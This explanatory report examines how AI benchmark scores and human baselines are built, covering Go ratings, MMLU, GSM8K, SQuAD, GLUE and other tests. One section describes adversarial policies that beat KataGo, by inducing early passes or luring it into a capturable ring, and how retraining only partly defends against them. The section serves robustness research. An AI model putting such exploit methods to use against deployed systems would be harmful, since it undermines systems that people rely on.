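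Neither measure converts safely into a human handicap. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, warned of this when he presented the handicaps, and AlphaGo's networks had no specific training for handicap games. In another forum thread, *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*, a player described the program Leela Zero's games against a professional known as Haylee. The program beat her decisively in an even game and again when it gave her two stones. With three stones she won easily, because the program started to play absurd moves. A human player who had won so clearly when giving two stones would probably have won when giving three as well.

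### A program that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

Experiments on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, showed that the assumption behind Elo ratings can fail badly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat it. Each of these adversaries played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but it had no access to the network's weights. During games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

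The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. These wins are weak evidence of playing strength, since they depended on those rules and on KataGo playing without search. The researchers stopped the attack by forbidding KataGo to pass while the outcome could still change.

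"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" also describes a second adversary, whose strategy is harder to dismiss. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

This "cyclic" adversary won all 1,048 of its games against KataGo playing without search. Search is measured in visits, which are roughly the steps KataGo takes through possible continuations before each move. When KataGo used 4,096 visits, which the researchers consider well above the level of the best human players, the adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. It still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

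Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. Amateurs lose to professionals, professionals lose to KataGo, and KataGo loses to the adversary. The adversary would be rated more than 600 points above KataGo based only on their games against each other, but below ordinary club players based on its games with people, so no single rating can describe both sets of results.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, learned it from the adversary's games. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS. He won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start that would make a professional almost certain to beat any opponent. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. Others have since used the attack against several leading programs.

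The adversary had trained only against KataGo, so it won just 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, another strong program. Several programs therefore share the weakness, but people adapted the attack to new opponents better than the adversary did.

### Attempts to close the gap

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 percent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

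Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They attacked newer versions of KataGo that had trained longer on cyclic positions. They also put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for an attack and KataGo learned to resist it.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Attack | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the defence | 4,096 | Original cyclic | 97% |
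| May 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained cyclic | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | New cyclic | 65% |
| December 2023 | 512 | "Gift" | 91% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | New cyclic | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | Ninth-round cyclic | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | Separately trained cyclic | 81% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more. All the other attacks still used a ring of stones, with variations a person would find easy to handle.

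The defences had some effect. Later versions reliably beat the adversaries they had trained against, and attacks on them succeeded less often than the original attack had at similar search settings. But training a new adversary took much less computing power than training the defence, and the one that won 81 percent of its games used less than 5 percent of what had gone into training its opponent.

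Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, and cyclic attacks beat that version too. They suspect that self-play training causes the weakness. A program that trains only by playing itself may never learn to judge positions that don't arise in those games.

### Superhuman against which opponents?

KataGo is superhuman in the sense that it would beat any professional who played normal Go, but its average result depends on its opponents. Players and analysts used KataGo for about three years before anyone is known to have exploited the weakness, so it was not apparent from ordinary games.

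Very large rating leads are especially sensitive to opponents a program rarely meets. Suppose a program wins 99.9 percent of its games against professionals, a lead of 1,200 points. If one game in a hundred were instead against someone who knew an attack that worked 97 percent of the time, the program's overall score would fall to 98.9 percent and its lead would shrink by a third, to about 790 points, even though the program was no weaker than before.

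A chart can therefore reasonably show Go programs above the human line for ordinary play, but they don't play every position better than people do. KataGo fails in some positions where even amateurs can see the danger.

### Human players learn from programs

The human baseline in Go may also have shifted since 2016. Professionals and amateurs have practised with KataGo and used it to analyse games since 2019, and AlphaGo Zero came to choose some corner sequences that professionals had not known. A program has already changed how people play backgammon. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) describe how TD-Gammon, developed in the early 1990s, played certain opening rolls more safely than people usually did at the time. Later computer analysis confirmed its choice, which is now standard.

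Ratings based on games between people can't measure progress that all professionals share, because such progress leaves the differences between them unchanged. Fan Hui's rating of 2,908, the anchor for AlphaGo's scale, likewise measures his standing among professionals of the time. To measure a general improvement, researchers would need a fixed reference, such as matches against an unchanged program or one program's assessment of human moves from different years.

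The cyclic attack is a narrow but clear example of people improving against machines. Learning this new strategy let Pelrine regularly beat programs he could not have expected to beat with normal play.

### Conditions for people and machines

Canaan and colleagues list seven ways a contest between a person and a machine can be unfair. Here they are applied to AlphaGo.

| Dimension | What each side would need to share | AlphaGo's case |
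|---|---|---|
| Input | The same information in the same form | Little difference, since both sides know the whole board |
| Output | The same actions, speed and precision | Little difference; a person placed AlphaGo's stones |
| Experience | Similar time spent playing | AlphaGo Zero trained on 29 million games against itself |
| Knowledge | The same knowledge compiled by others | The first version learned from 160,000 human games |
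| Compute | Similar computing power | 176 GPUs against Fan Hui |
| Psychological | The same exposure to fear and fatigue | Only the human player could get tired or nervous |
| Common sense | The same general knowledge of the world | Little role in Go |

People disagree about how much these differences matter. Toby Manning, who refereed the Fan Hui match, said in the British Go Association's *Computer beats Go professional in a five game whitewash* that Fan Hui was at no disadvantage against a machine, but Ke Jie thought psychological factors might be humans' weakest point.

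Input and output matter far more in video games, where players act continuously and see only part of the game at a time. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals at the strategy game StarCraft II in private matches. It could observe all the visible parts of the map at once, while people have to move a camera. DeepMind then made it control a camera too, and it lost a live match to one of the same professionals. The change may have contributed to the loss, but one match isn't enough to tell how much. Critics also objected that AlphaStar directed many units at once with inhuman efficiency.

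In Dota 2, a game between teams of five, OpenAI's program directly received details such as the health of every visible unit, which a person would have to click on each unit to see. OpenAI gave it a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, comparable to a person's, but observers still saw it interrupt spells and coordinate attacks in ways that seemed impossible for people. Early matches used simplified rules. OpenAI later dropped most of the restrictions but still limited the choice of characters, so when the program beat the world champions, OG, in 2019, they were playing a narrower game than usual. When OpenAI opened the program to the public for four days, it won 99.4 percent of its competitive games, but one human team beat it ten times in a row.

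Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would require a machine essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human. This is a strong argument against treating victory in a game as proof of human-level intelligence, but a weaker objection to the claim that a program can beat professionals at Go on stated hardware and time limits, because that claim doesn't require the two sides to be alike.

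## Language-model scores: prompts, repeated tries and faulty questions

Language models mostly take tests with an answer key, so nobody has to estimate their strength from games against each other. But their scores depend partly on how they are tested. In 2023 Google's Gemini Ultra scored 83.7 percent on MMLU with one way of posing the questions and 90.0 percent with another. The exam's usual human baseline, 89.8 percent, lies between the two. The number of tries, leaked questions and errors in the answer key can also change a score, sometimes by more than the gap between the leading models.

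### Training for a test and seeing a few examples

GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks that appear on many charts, came with training sets. Research teams took a network already trained on a large body of text, trained it further on labelled examples of each task, and scored it on the test set. The model had therefore been trained on questions in exactly the same format as the test. A high score showed that it could learn these tasks from examples, but is weak evidence of how well it would do on tasks it hadn't been trained on.

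MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and testers usually give it to general models. They show the model five solved questions from a subject before the question it has to answer, a method called few-shot prompting. The examples show the model what an answer should look like, but they don't change the model itself.

Training a model on a benchmark and prompting it with a few examples can give very different scores. In OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, the model scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE with 32 examples per task in the prompt, while the best model trained on the benchmark scored 89.0. A chart that switched from trained to prompted models that year would have shown a 17-point drop, even as general models were becoming much more useful.

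Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the tester can choose how much effort they put into it. For some models, a score is hard to interpret without knowing this setting. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave recent models 544 questions that most people find easy. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 55.0 percent correctly with almost no effort allowed and 83.8 percent at its high setting. The stronger Gemini 4 Neon scored about 97 percent at both its low and its highest setting.

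Access to tools can also affect scores. Kelly and colleagues didn't let the models search the web or run code. With code, a model could sort a list or count letters exactly, so the same questions would measure a different skill.

### What counts as a correct answer

Scoring a multiple-choice test only requires comparing letters. When a model writes its own answer, the simplest scoring rule is *exact match*, which counts an answer as correct only if it is the same as a reference answer, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. Exact match gives no credit for "Broncos" if the reference answer is "Denver Broncos".

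*F1* gives partial credit for shared words:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

P is the share of the words in the model's answer that appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. In the example, P is 1 and R is 0.5, so F1 is 0.67. The reading test SQuAD 2.0 scores answers by both exact match and F1, and a model's F1 score can't be lower than its exact-match score.

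A tester who lets the model try several times also needs a rule for combining the attempts. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. A *majority vote* scores only the most common answer. The *all-tries-correct* score is the probability that all k attempts are correct. Suppose a model has an independent 70 percent chance of solving a question on each attempt.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
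|---|---|---|
| One try | 0.7 | 70% |
| At least two of three correct (majority vote) | 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ | 78% |
| Any of three correct (pass@3) | 1 − 0.3³ | 97% |
| All three correct | 0.7³ | 34% |

The model is the same in every row. Pass@3 makes sense for tasks where answers can be checked, such as writing a computer program that can be run against automatic tests. Without such a check, a user can't reliably pick the right answer from three different ones, so 97 percent overstates how useful the model would be. A majority vote needs no check, but it works only if the right answer is the most common one. If the model had a 40 percent chance of being right on each attempt and gave the same wrong answer whenever it failed, a majority vote of three would lower its score to 35 percent.

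In practice, a model's tries at the same question are not independent. A model might solve 70 percent of the questions every time and the other 30 percent never, in which case all four rules would give 70 percent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model in Kelly and colleagues' main comparison, falls between that case and full independence. It scores 68.7 percent with one try, 83.6 percent if any of four tries may succeed and 52.6 percent if all four must. With independent tries, the last two figures would be 99 and 22 percent. The model therefore nearly always solves some questions, nearly always misses others, and varies from try to try on the rest.

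### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU

When Google announced Gemini in December 2023, it compared Gemini Ultra's 90.0 percent on MMLU with 86.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4's score came from the usual prompt with five solved questions, while Gemini Ultra's came from a procedure with 32 attempts per question. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) cites the announcement as an example of how non-standard prompting makes MMLU scores hard to compare.

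Google's technical report on Gemini includes the missing combinations:

| Model | Five solved examples | 32 reasoned attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 83.7% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 leads by 2.7 points in the first column, and Gemini Ultra leads by the same amount in the second. The announcement compared Gemini Ultra's higher score with GPT-4's lower one, which gave Gemini Ultra a lead of 3.6 points.

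In the 32-attempt procedure, the model wrote out its reasoning 32 times, and Google counted the most common answer if enough of the attempts agreed. Otherwise, Google counted the model's single most likely answer, given without written reasoning. Google chose the required level of agreement for each model, using a separate set of questions. With an ordinary vote among the 32 attempts, Gemini Ultra scored only 85.0 percent, so most of its gain came from the rule for when to use the vote.

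Both columns are legitimate measurements. The first is closer to what a user got from a single quick question, and the second to what a developer could get by using much more computing power. But Google presented Gemini Ultra as the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU, and only the second column supports dating that milestone to Gemini Ultra.

### One model, three MMLU scores

Testers who agree to use five solved examples can still get different MMLU scores, because the benchmark doesn't fully specify how to read off a model's answer. In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's model LLaMA scored much lower there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs for running MMLU on the same models.

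| Program | How it decides which option the model chose | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | The most probable of the letters A, B, C and D | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| HELM, from Stanford | The model's most probable next word or symbol, which counts as wrong if it isn't the right letter | 63.7% | 57.1% |
| Harness, from EleutherAI | The most probable complete answer, including its text | 48.8% | 52.7% |

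LLaMA loses 15 points with the third program. It leads the other model by 6.6 points under HELM but trails it by 3.9 under the version of the Harness that the leaderboard was using. The programs measure slightly different things, because a model can rate the correct letter, B, as the most probable and still rate the full text of option C as more probable than that of option B.

Leaderboard users offered other explanations. In the thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, one wrote that the Harness had split LLaMA's text into tokens incorrectly and that a later version would raise the scores of LLaMA-based models by about five points on average. In *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, another pointed out that Meta had used custom prompts without publishing them. But a third user reproduced the paper's score with HELM, which suggests that the unpublished prompts were not the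 main cause of the lower scores.

Differences of this size matter most when a chart combines scores from several sources. A 15-point rise between two models might reflect progress or a change in the program used to produce the scores. Scores that one team produced with one program are safer to compare, even if another program would give higher numbers.

### Easy questions and consistent answers

Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, designed Humanity's First Exam to measure how consistently models answer easy questions. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four. One family might have a question about how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, plus three variants with different details. The researchers collected six answers per question from each model. If c of the six are correct, the scores for k tries are:

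pass@k = 1 − C(6 − c, k)/C(6, k)

all k tries correct = C(c, k)/C(6, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If a model answers a question correctly in five of six tries, its single-try score is 83 percent and its pass@4, the chance that at least one of four tries is correct, is 100 percent. Its score for getting all four tries right is only C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33 percent.

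The strictest score multiplies these all-tries-correct scores across a family to estimate the chance that a model gets all 16 tries right, four on each question. A model that gets 23 of its 24 collected tries right would score only 33 percent for that family. The most lenient score requires only one correct answer in the 16 tries.

| Model | One try | All four tries on a question | Any of 16 tries in a family | All 16 tries in a family |
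|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 98.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

All 18 models in the main comparison reach 98.5 percent or higher on the lenient score, so the benchmark is saturated by that measure. On the strict score, computed from the same answers, the best model falls short of full consistency on one family in 13 and the weakest on four in five.

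The strict score, which requires all 16 tries to succeed, magnifies small differences. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points with one try and by 29.4 points on the strict score. Much of this widening occurs because a small chance of error on each try becomes a large chance of at least one error over 16, so it isn't evidence of a separate weakness in Opus. The single-try score is more relevant to a person who asks one question, and the strict score to a company that runs the same step thousands of times and needs to know how often something goes wrong.

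About half of the shortfall from perfect consistency comes from questions that a model missed on all six tries, and the rest from questions it missed on only some tries. Among the top 12 models, most families with a failure had failures on only one of the four questions, often the same one for many models. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant at least once, for a total of 78 failures in 108 tries, while the other three questions produced 11 failures in total. The researchers checked that family by hand and found no fault in it, so a small change in detail seems to have made the question much harder for models.

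More reasoning helped mainly with text and symbols. Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score rose from 55.1 percent at low reasoning effort to 97.5 percent at high effort on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on pictures. A language model that sorted all the wrong answers by cause classified 73 percent as errors of visual perception, and a second model gave nearly the same share.

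Some of the scoring rules are debatable. For example, a refusal counts as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6 percent of its tries, and counting refusals and other missing answers as correct would raise its strict score from 63.0 to 67.4 percent. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the failures and flagged about 3 percent of the answers marked wrong as possibly right. The review didn't cover answers that the grader had accepted, so nobody knows how many wrong answers got credit.

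The questions are also harder for models than an average sample of easy ones, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one model from a small panel had failed it at least once. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly such selection can mislead. If two models each solve half of all tasks, and a test includes only tasks that the first solves and the second fails, the first will score 100 percent and the second zero, although they are equally able. This problem is milder in Humanity's First Exam, because 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished choosing questions. The scores don't measure how often a model fails on everyday requests. They also lack a matching human baseline, since the people in the study answered only one question from each family, once.

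### Contamination

A model may also score well because its training data included the benchmark's questions or answers, a problem called contamination. Developers train language models on huge collections of internet text, where popular test questions appear in research papers, code repositories and discussions. Discover's *How Leaky Datasets Undermine AI Math Reasoning Claims* explains this concern for GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. A model trained on a problem and its solution could repeat the answer without working it out.

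The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. This requires access to the data, which developers seldom give, and it can miss reworded questions. A match shows that the model could have learned the question, but not that its score rose as a result.

Outsiders can test a model's memory instead. In one test, they hide an answer option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. A model that reproduces the option word for word has probably seen the question, since a wrong option is hard to work out from the others. Wohnig and colleagues cite an audit in which GPT-4 filled in hidden MMLU options 57 percent of the time, and other audits that found more than 45 percent overlap between question-answering benchmarks and available text. They use these figures to argue for their own testing platform. Neither figure measures how many points of a model's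 score come from memory.

To check whether scores are inflated, researchers need fresh questions of the same difficulty. In 2024 a team wrote GSM1k, a new set of problems that imitates GSM8K. To test the resemblance, the team showed people four old problems and one new one and asked them to pick the odd one out. People did barely better than chance. Several families of models scored consistently higher on the old problems, by up to 8 points, which is good evidence that their GSM8K scores were inflated. The leading models did about equally well on both sets.

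The models with inflated scores could still solve many problems they had never seen. Contamination was probably not the only cause of the gap, because developers can also tune a model towards GSM8K by choosing similar training problems or keeping whichever version scores best. The ImageNet contest used hidden labels and submission limits to guard against this kind of adaptation.

Evidence from newer competition problems is also mixed. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, tested models on mathematics contests soon after the problems came out. They found strong signs of contamination in scores on the 2024 AIME, the school competition on the AI Index's chart. But the best models also did well on harder contests from 2025 that they couldn't have seen in training. An AIME curve may therefore be several points too high in places and still show the general rise correctly.

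These results may not hold for later models, whose developers had more time to collect test questions. In 2025 critics accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark data, which the company disputed, according to Stanford HAI. Keeping questions secret offers better protection than checking afterwards. Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions, but outsiders then have to trust them about the quality of the rest.

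### Wrong keys and faulty graders

Even a model that has never seen a test can lose points for a correct answer. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, divide the faults they found into ambiguous questions, incorrect answer keys and grading mistakes. They give many examples:

- A GSM8K problem about four girls raising money for a carnival has the official answer 2,280 dollars. The amounts add up to 2,180.
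- An MMLU question in econometrics refers to "question 21", which the model never sees.
- The MMLU key says that a "parsimonious" statistical model includes too many variables. The word means the opposite.
- A GSM8K problem about popsicles and ice cream has the correct answer 7 dollars. The automatic grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

The first three faults are in the benchmark's questions, so they affect every tester who uses the original set. The last is in one grading program, and it particularly lowers the scores of models that tend to write prices with cents, regardless of their skill at arithmetic.

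Gema and colleagues, cited by Truong and colleagues, re-annotated 5,700 MMLU questions and estimated that about 6.5 percent of all questions in the benchmark contain an error, or roughly 900 of 14,000. Gemini Ultra's lead over the human experts was 0.2 points, or about 28 questions. Correcting the answer key could easily have removed that lead or widened it by several points, and would probably have changed the human baseline too.

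An earlier review of GSM8K found 88 invalid questions among the 997 in the version that Truong and colleagues analysed. Stanford AI Lab's summary of the research gives this as an error rate of up to 5 percent, but 88 out of 997 is 8.8 percent. Truong's team found another 16, for a total of 104, or 10.4 percent. Most leading models score above 90 percent, so this many faulty questions can determine how they rank. The paper reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, moved from third-lowest to second place when the test was revised.

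### How Truong and colleagues searched for faults

Checking every question by hand would take too long, so the researchers used the pattern of models' answers to decide where to look. They started with a common assumption, that a model's average score sums up its ability on a benchmark. If that is true, the chance of a correct answer should follow the Rasch model from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − z)))

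Here θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula, with the question in place of the opponent. A more able model should have a better chance on every question, so models that get one question right should also tend to get the others right. When strong models often miss a question that weaker models answer "correctly", the answer key may be wrong.

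The team calculated how closely success on each question correlated with success on the others, and ranked the questions from most to least suspicious. Reviewers with relevant knowledge then examined the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. For example, two medical professionals checked the medical questions. *Precision at 50* is the share of these 50 questions that the reviewers found faulty.

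A question can show a strange pattern without being faulty, because it may test a different skill from the rest. The method assumes that one number describes a model's ability, which is only roughly true. It can also miss a fault that affects all models equally. It worked better with more models from more developers, but the researchers had only 40 to 91 models per benchmark, many of them similar.

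### The AI Index's "error rates up to 42%"

The *AI Index Report 2026* cites this study in one of its main findings, that benchmarks have "error rates up to 42% on widely used evaluations". The report gives invalid-question rates from 2 percent on MMLU Math to 42 percent on GSM8K. But the vertical axis of its chart is labeled "Precision@50", which is the share of invalid questions among the 50 most suspicious ones, not in the whole benchmark.

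The values on the Index's chart can't be precision figures either. Precision on 50 questions has to be an even percentage, because each question is worth 2 percent, but the Index shows 9, 23 and 31 percent. Truong and colleagues explain that their chart prints the number of faulty questions beside each bar, and their highest precision is 84 percent, or 42 out of 50. The Index almost certainly copied these counts and added a percent sign, so the table treats the Index's numbers as counts.

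| Benchmark | Number on the Index's chart | Share of the 50 suspicious questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 42 | 84% | 4.2% of 997 |
| MMLU, five subjects | 31 | 62% | 5.5% of 565 |
| ThaiExam | 26 | 52% | 4.6% of 560 |
| MedQA | 23 | 46% | 2.3% of 998 |
| AIR-Bench | 9 | 18% | 0.2% of 5,693 |
| MMLU professional medicine | 6 | 12% | 2.3% of 261 |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 6 | 12% | 2.4% of 252 |
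| OpenBookQA | 2 | 4% | 0.4% of 500 |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 2 | 4% | 0.7% of 271 |

The last column gives minimum rates because reviewers checked only 50 questions per benchmark in this part of the study. For example, the true rate for GSM8K is at least 10.4 percent, the combined figure from the two reviews. No column gives a 42 percent error rate for GSM8K.

The rate of faulty questions can be higher if grading mistakes count. The researchers separately reviewed the first 100 GSM8K questions, as graded in Stanford's HELM, and found about 30 percent invalid. About 93 percent of those faults were grading issues, such as the rejected "$7.00". The 30 percent figure therefore describes GSM8K together with HELM's grader, and a better grader would remove most of the faults without changing any questions.

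Of the 450 questions flagged for review across nine benchmarks, 147 were faulty, or about one in three. In a Stanford HAI news article, Truong exaggerates this share, saying that more than eight in ten flagged questions had demonstrable flaws. That is true of GSM8K, but not of the nine benchmarks combined.

About 10 percent of GSM8K's questions are in doubt, and many of those are ambiguous rather than plainly wrong. A model can therefore score in the low or middle nineties without memorising the official answers, and only the last few points are suspect. If 42 percent of the official answers were wrong, correct reasoning alone couldn't get a model much above 58 percent, so a score of 95 percent would be strong evidence that it had memorised them.

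## Who the humans are in language and exam benchmarks

SuperGLUE and MMLU happen to have the same human baseline, 89.8 percent. SuperGLUE's comes mostly from votes among briefly trained crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. MMLU's is an estimate that researchers made from published exam results and some guesswork. They also tested crowd workers on MMLU, who scored 34.5 percent. A chart that used 34.5 percent as the human baseline instead of 89.8 percent would show AI overtaking people on MMLU more than three years earlier.

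### SQuAD: one worker's answer against the others'

In SQuAD, the reader highlights the words in a Wikipedia passage that answer a question. Crowd workers wrote the questions and the first set of answers. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) then paid other workers $9 an hour to answer the test questions again, at a recommended pace of five questions in two minutes. Each question then had at least three answers, and the team treated one as the human's attempt and the rest as the answer key. People scored 77.0 percent by exact match and 86.8 percent by F1, which gives partial credit for shared words.

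The human score measures how well workers agree with each other. Someone who highlights "in late May" when the others chose "May" loses points without having misread anything. The model also has a small advantage, because its answer can match any of the collected answers, while a person's answer is compared only with those of the other workers. Suppose each collected answer has an independent 60 percent chance of matching a good response exactly. A person giving good responses would score 84 percent against two answers, while a model giving equally good ones would score 94 percent against three. The real advantage is smaller, since workers' answers tend to agree, but it always favours the model.

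The human figure also changed between reports. It rose to 91.2 F1 for version 1.1 of the test. Easier questions probably don't explain the rise, because the 2016 paper describes one model's results on versions 1.0 and 1.1 as similar. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival reading test, used a different method and gives 80.7 F1 for people on SQuAD. *FQuAD* (2020), a French version, treats each of three answers in turn as the human attempt and averages the results, which avoids choosing one arbitrarily. Its human exact-match score was 78.4 percent on the original test questions and 74.1 percent on a later batch, so even a careful human baseline applies only to the questions people answered.

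SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that the passage can't answer. To measure human performance on it, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang took a majority vote over an average of 4.8 answers per question (*Know What You Don't Know*, 2018). They paid $10.50 an hour and suggested spending a minute on each question. The majority vote scored 89.5 F1. They wrote that the earlier method, which used a single person's answer, probably underestimated human performance.

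*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) says models passed the human F1 score on SQuAD 1.1 in September 2018 and on SQuAD 2.0 in March 2019. By exact match, models had overtaken people on version 1.1 by June 2018. On SQuAD 2.0, the model scored 89.47 and the human score rounds to 89.5, so the model led by at most 0.02 points, or about two of the 8,862 test questions. The report describes the people as answering multiple-choice questions, but they answered by highlighting text.

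### GLUE and SuperGLUE: crowd workers who vote

Nangia and Bowman (*Human vs. Muppet*, 2019) hired crowd workers for all nine GLUE tasks. Each worker practised on 20 examples and needed to get 65 percent right to continue. Five workers, paid an average of $17 an hour, then labelled each of 500 random test examples per task, or 145 for the smallest task. Their majority votes scored 87.1, while the best model at the time scored 83.9.

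A majority vote among workers can score higher than a typical single worker, as it can with a language model's repeated tries, but the gain is smaller when workers get the same examples wrong.

Nangia and Bowman call their figure for human performance conservative, and results on two tasks support them. When judging whether a sentence is grammatical, crowd workers scored 66.4, while linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 in an earlier study. When deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, the workers were right 80.4 percent of the time, while the language model BERT was right 89.3 percent of the time after training on 364,000 labelled pairs. The researchers found it hard to write short instructions that matched the official labels, so the workers may have lost points because they didn't know the labelling convention.

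They also trained BERT on at most 500 examples per task. Its average score fell from 80.5 to 68.5, and its score on the Quora pairs dropped to 75.4 percent, below that of the crowd workers. People therefore learned these tasks from far fewer examples than BERT needed, even the tasks where the fully trained model beat them.

*SuperGLUE* (2019), the successor to GLUE, tested both people and BERT on candidate tasks and dropped those where BERT beat people or came close. On one rejected task, recognising paraphrases, BERT scored 91.9 percent and people scored 84. Part of the human lead when SuperGLUE came out therefore came from this selection.

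The SuperGLUE human average of 89.8 covers eight tasks. The figures for four of them come from earlier papers. For the other four, crowd workers practised on up to 30 examples, and those who scored at or above the median went on to the test. The test used 100 random examples per task, except for one task that used the whole test set. Five workers, paid $23.75 an hour, voted on each example.

### MMLU and GPQA: measured and estimated experts

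*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk scored 34.5 percent on MMLU, but doesn't give the number of workers or their pay alongside the score. Each question has four options, so random guessing gives 25 percent. Someone who knew 13 percent of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 34.5 percent.

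The 89.8 percent for experts is an estimate, not the result of people taking MMLU. Many of the questions come from practice material for real exams, so the researchers used the 95th-percentile scores on those exams. For the US Medical Licensing Examination, that score was about 87 percent. Where they had no such scores, they made "an educated guess". Few people, if any, would be at the 95th percentile in law, medicine, physics and all the other subjects at once, so the estimate describes an imaginary team with a very strong candidate for each exam.

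The 2023 paper GPQA has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists, who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field, scored 65 percent. Skilled people from other fields scored 34 percent, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

The AI Index uses a human score of 81.2 percent for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. The creators chose these questions largely because the specialists agreed on the answer and most of the non-specialists got it wrong. The specialists' answers were used both to select the questions and to calculate the human score, so that score is too high to predict how new specialists would do. Specialists OpenAI recruited separately in 2024 scored about 70 percent on Diamond. OpenAI's o1-preview passed that figure in September 2024, about three months before o3 passed 81.2 percent.

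### ARC-AGI and OSWorld

ARC-AGI is a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. For the second version, released in 2025, the organisers tested more than 400 members of the public. They kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. The organisers report a score of 100 percent for the human panel and about 60 percent for the average participant.

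The average participant can score 60 percent while the panel scores 100 percent. If nine people try each puzzle and each has an independent 60 percent chance of solving it, at least two will succeed on 99.6 percent of the puzzles on average. Discarding the remaining puzzles raises the panel's score to 100 percent. A model that solves 80 percent would score well above the average participant and well below the panel.

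OSWorld's human baseline comes from computer science students with basic software skills. According to *OSWorld* (2024), they had never seen the tasks or used the software before. They completed 72.36 percent of the 369 tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds per task. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, for example because the feature doesn't exist, and the right response is to recognise this. Someone who uses these programs every day would probably do better, so a model that scores above 72.36 percent has outperformed capable newcomers but not necessarily experienced office workers.

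| Benchmark | People | Questions or tasks | Conditions | Human figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | One crowd worker's answer | Whole test set | $9 an hour, 24 seconds a question, passage in view | 91.2 F1 (86.8 for version 1.0) |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Vote of 4.8 crowd workers on average | Whole test set | $10.50 an hour, one minute a question, article in view | 89.5 F1 |
| GLUE | Vote of five crowd workers | Up to 500 per task | $17 an hour, 20 practice examples | 87.1 |
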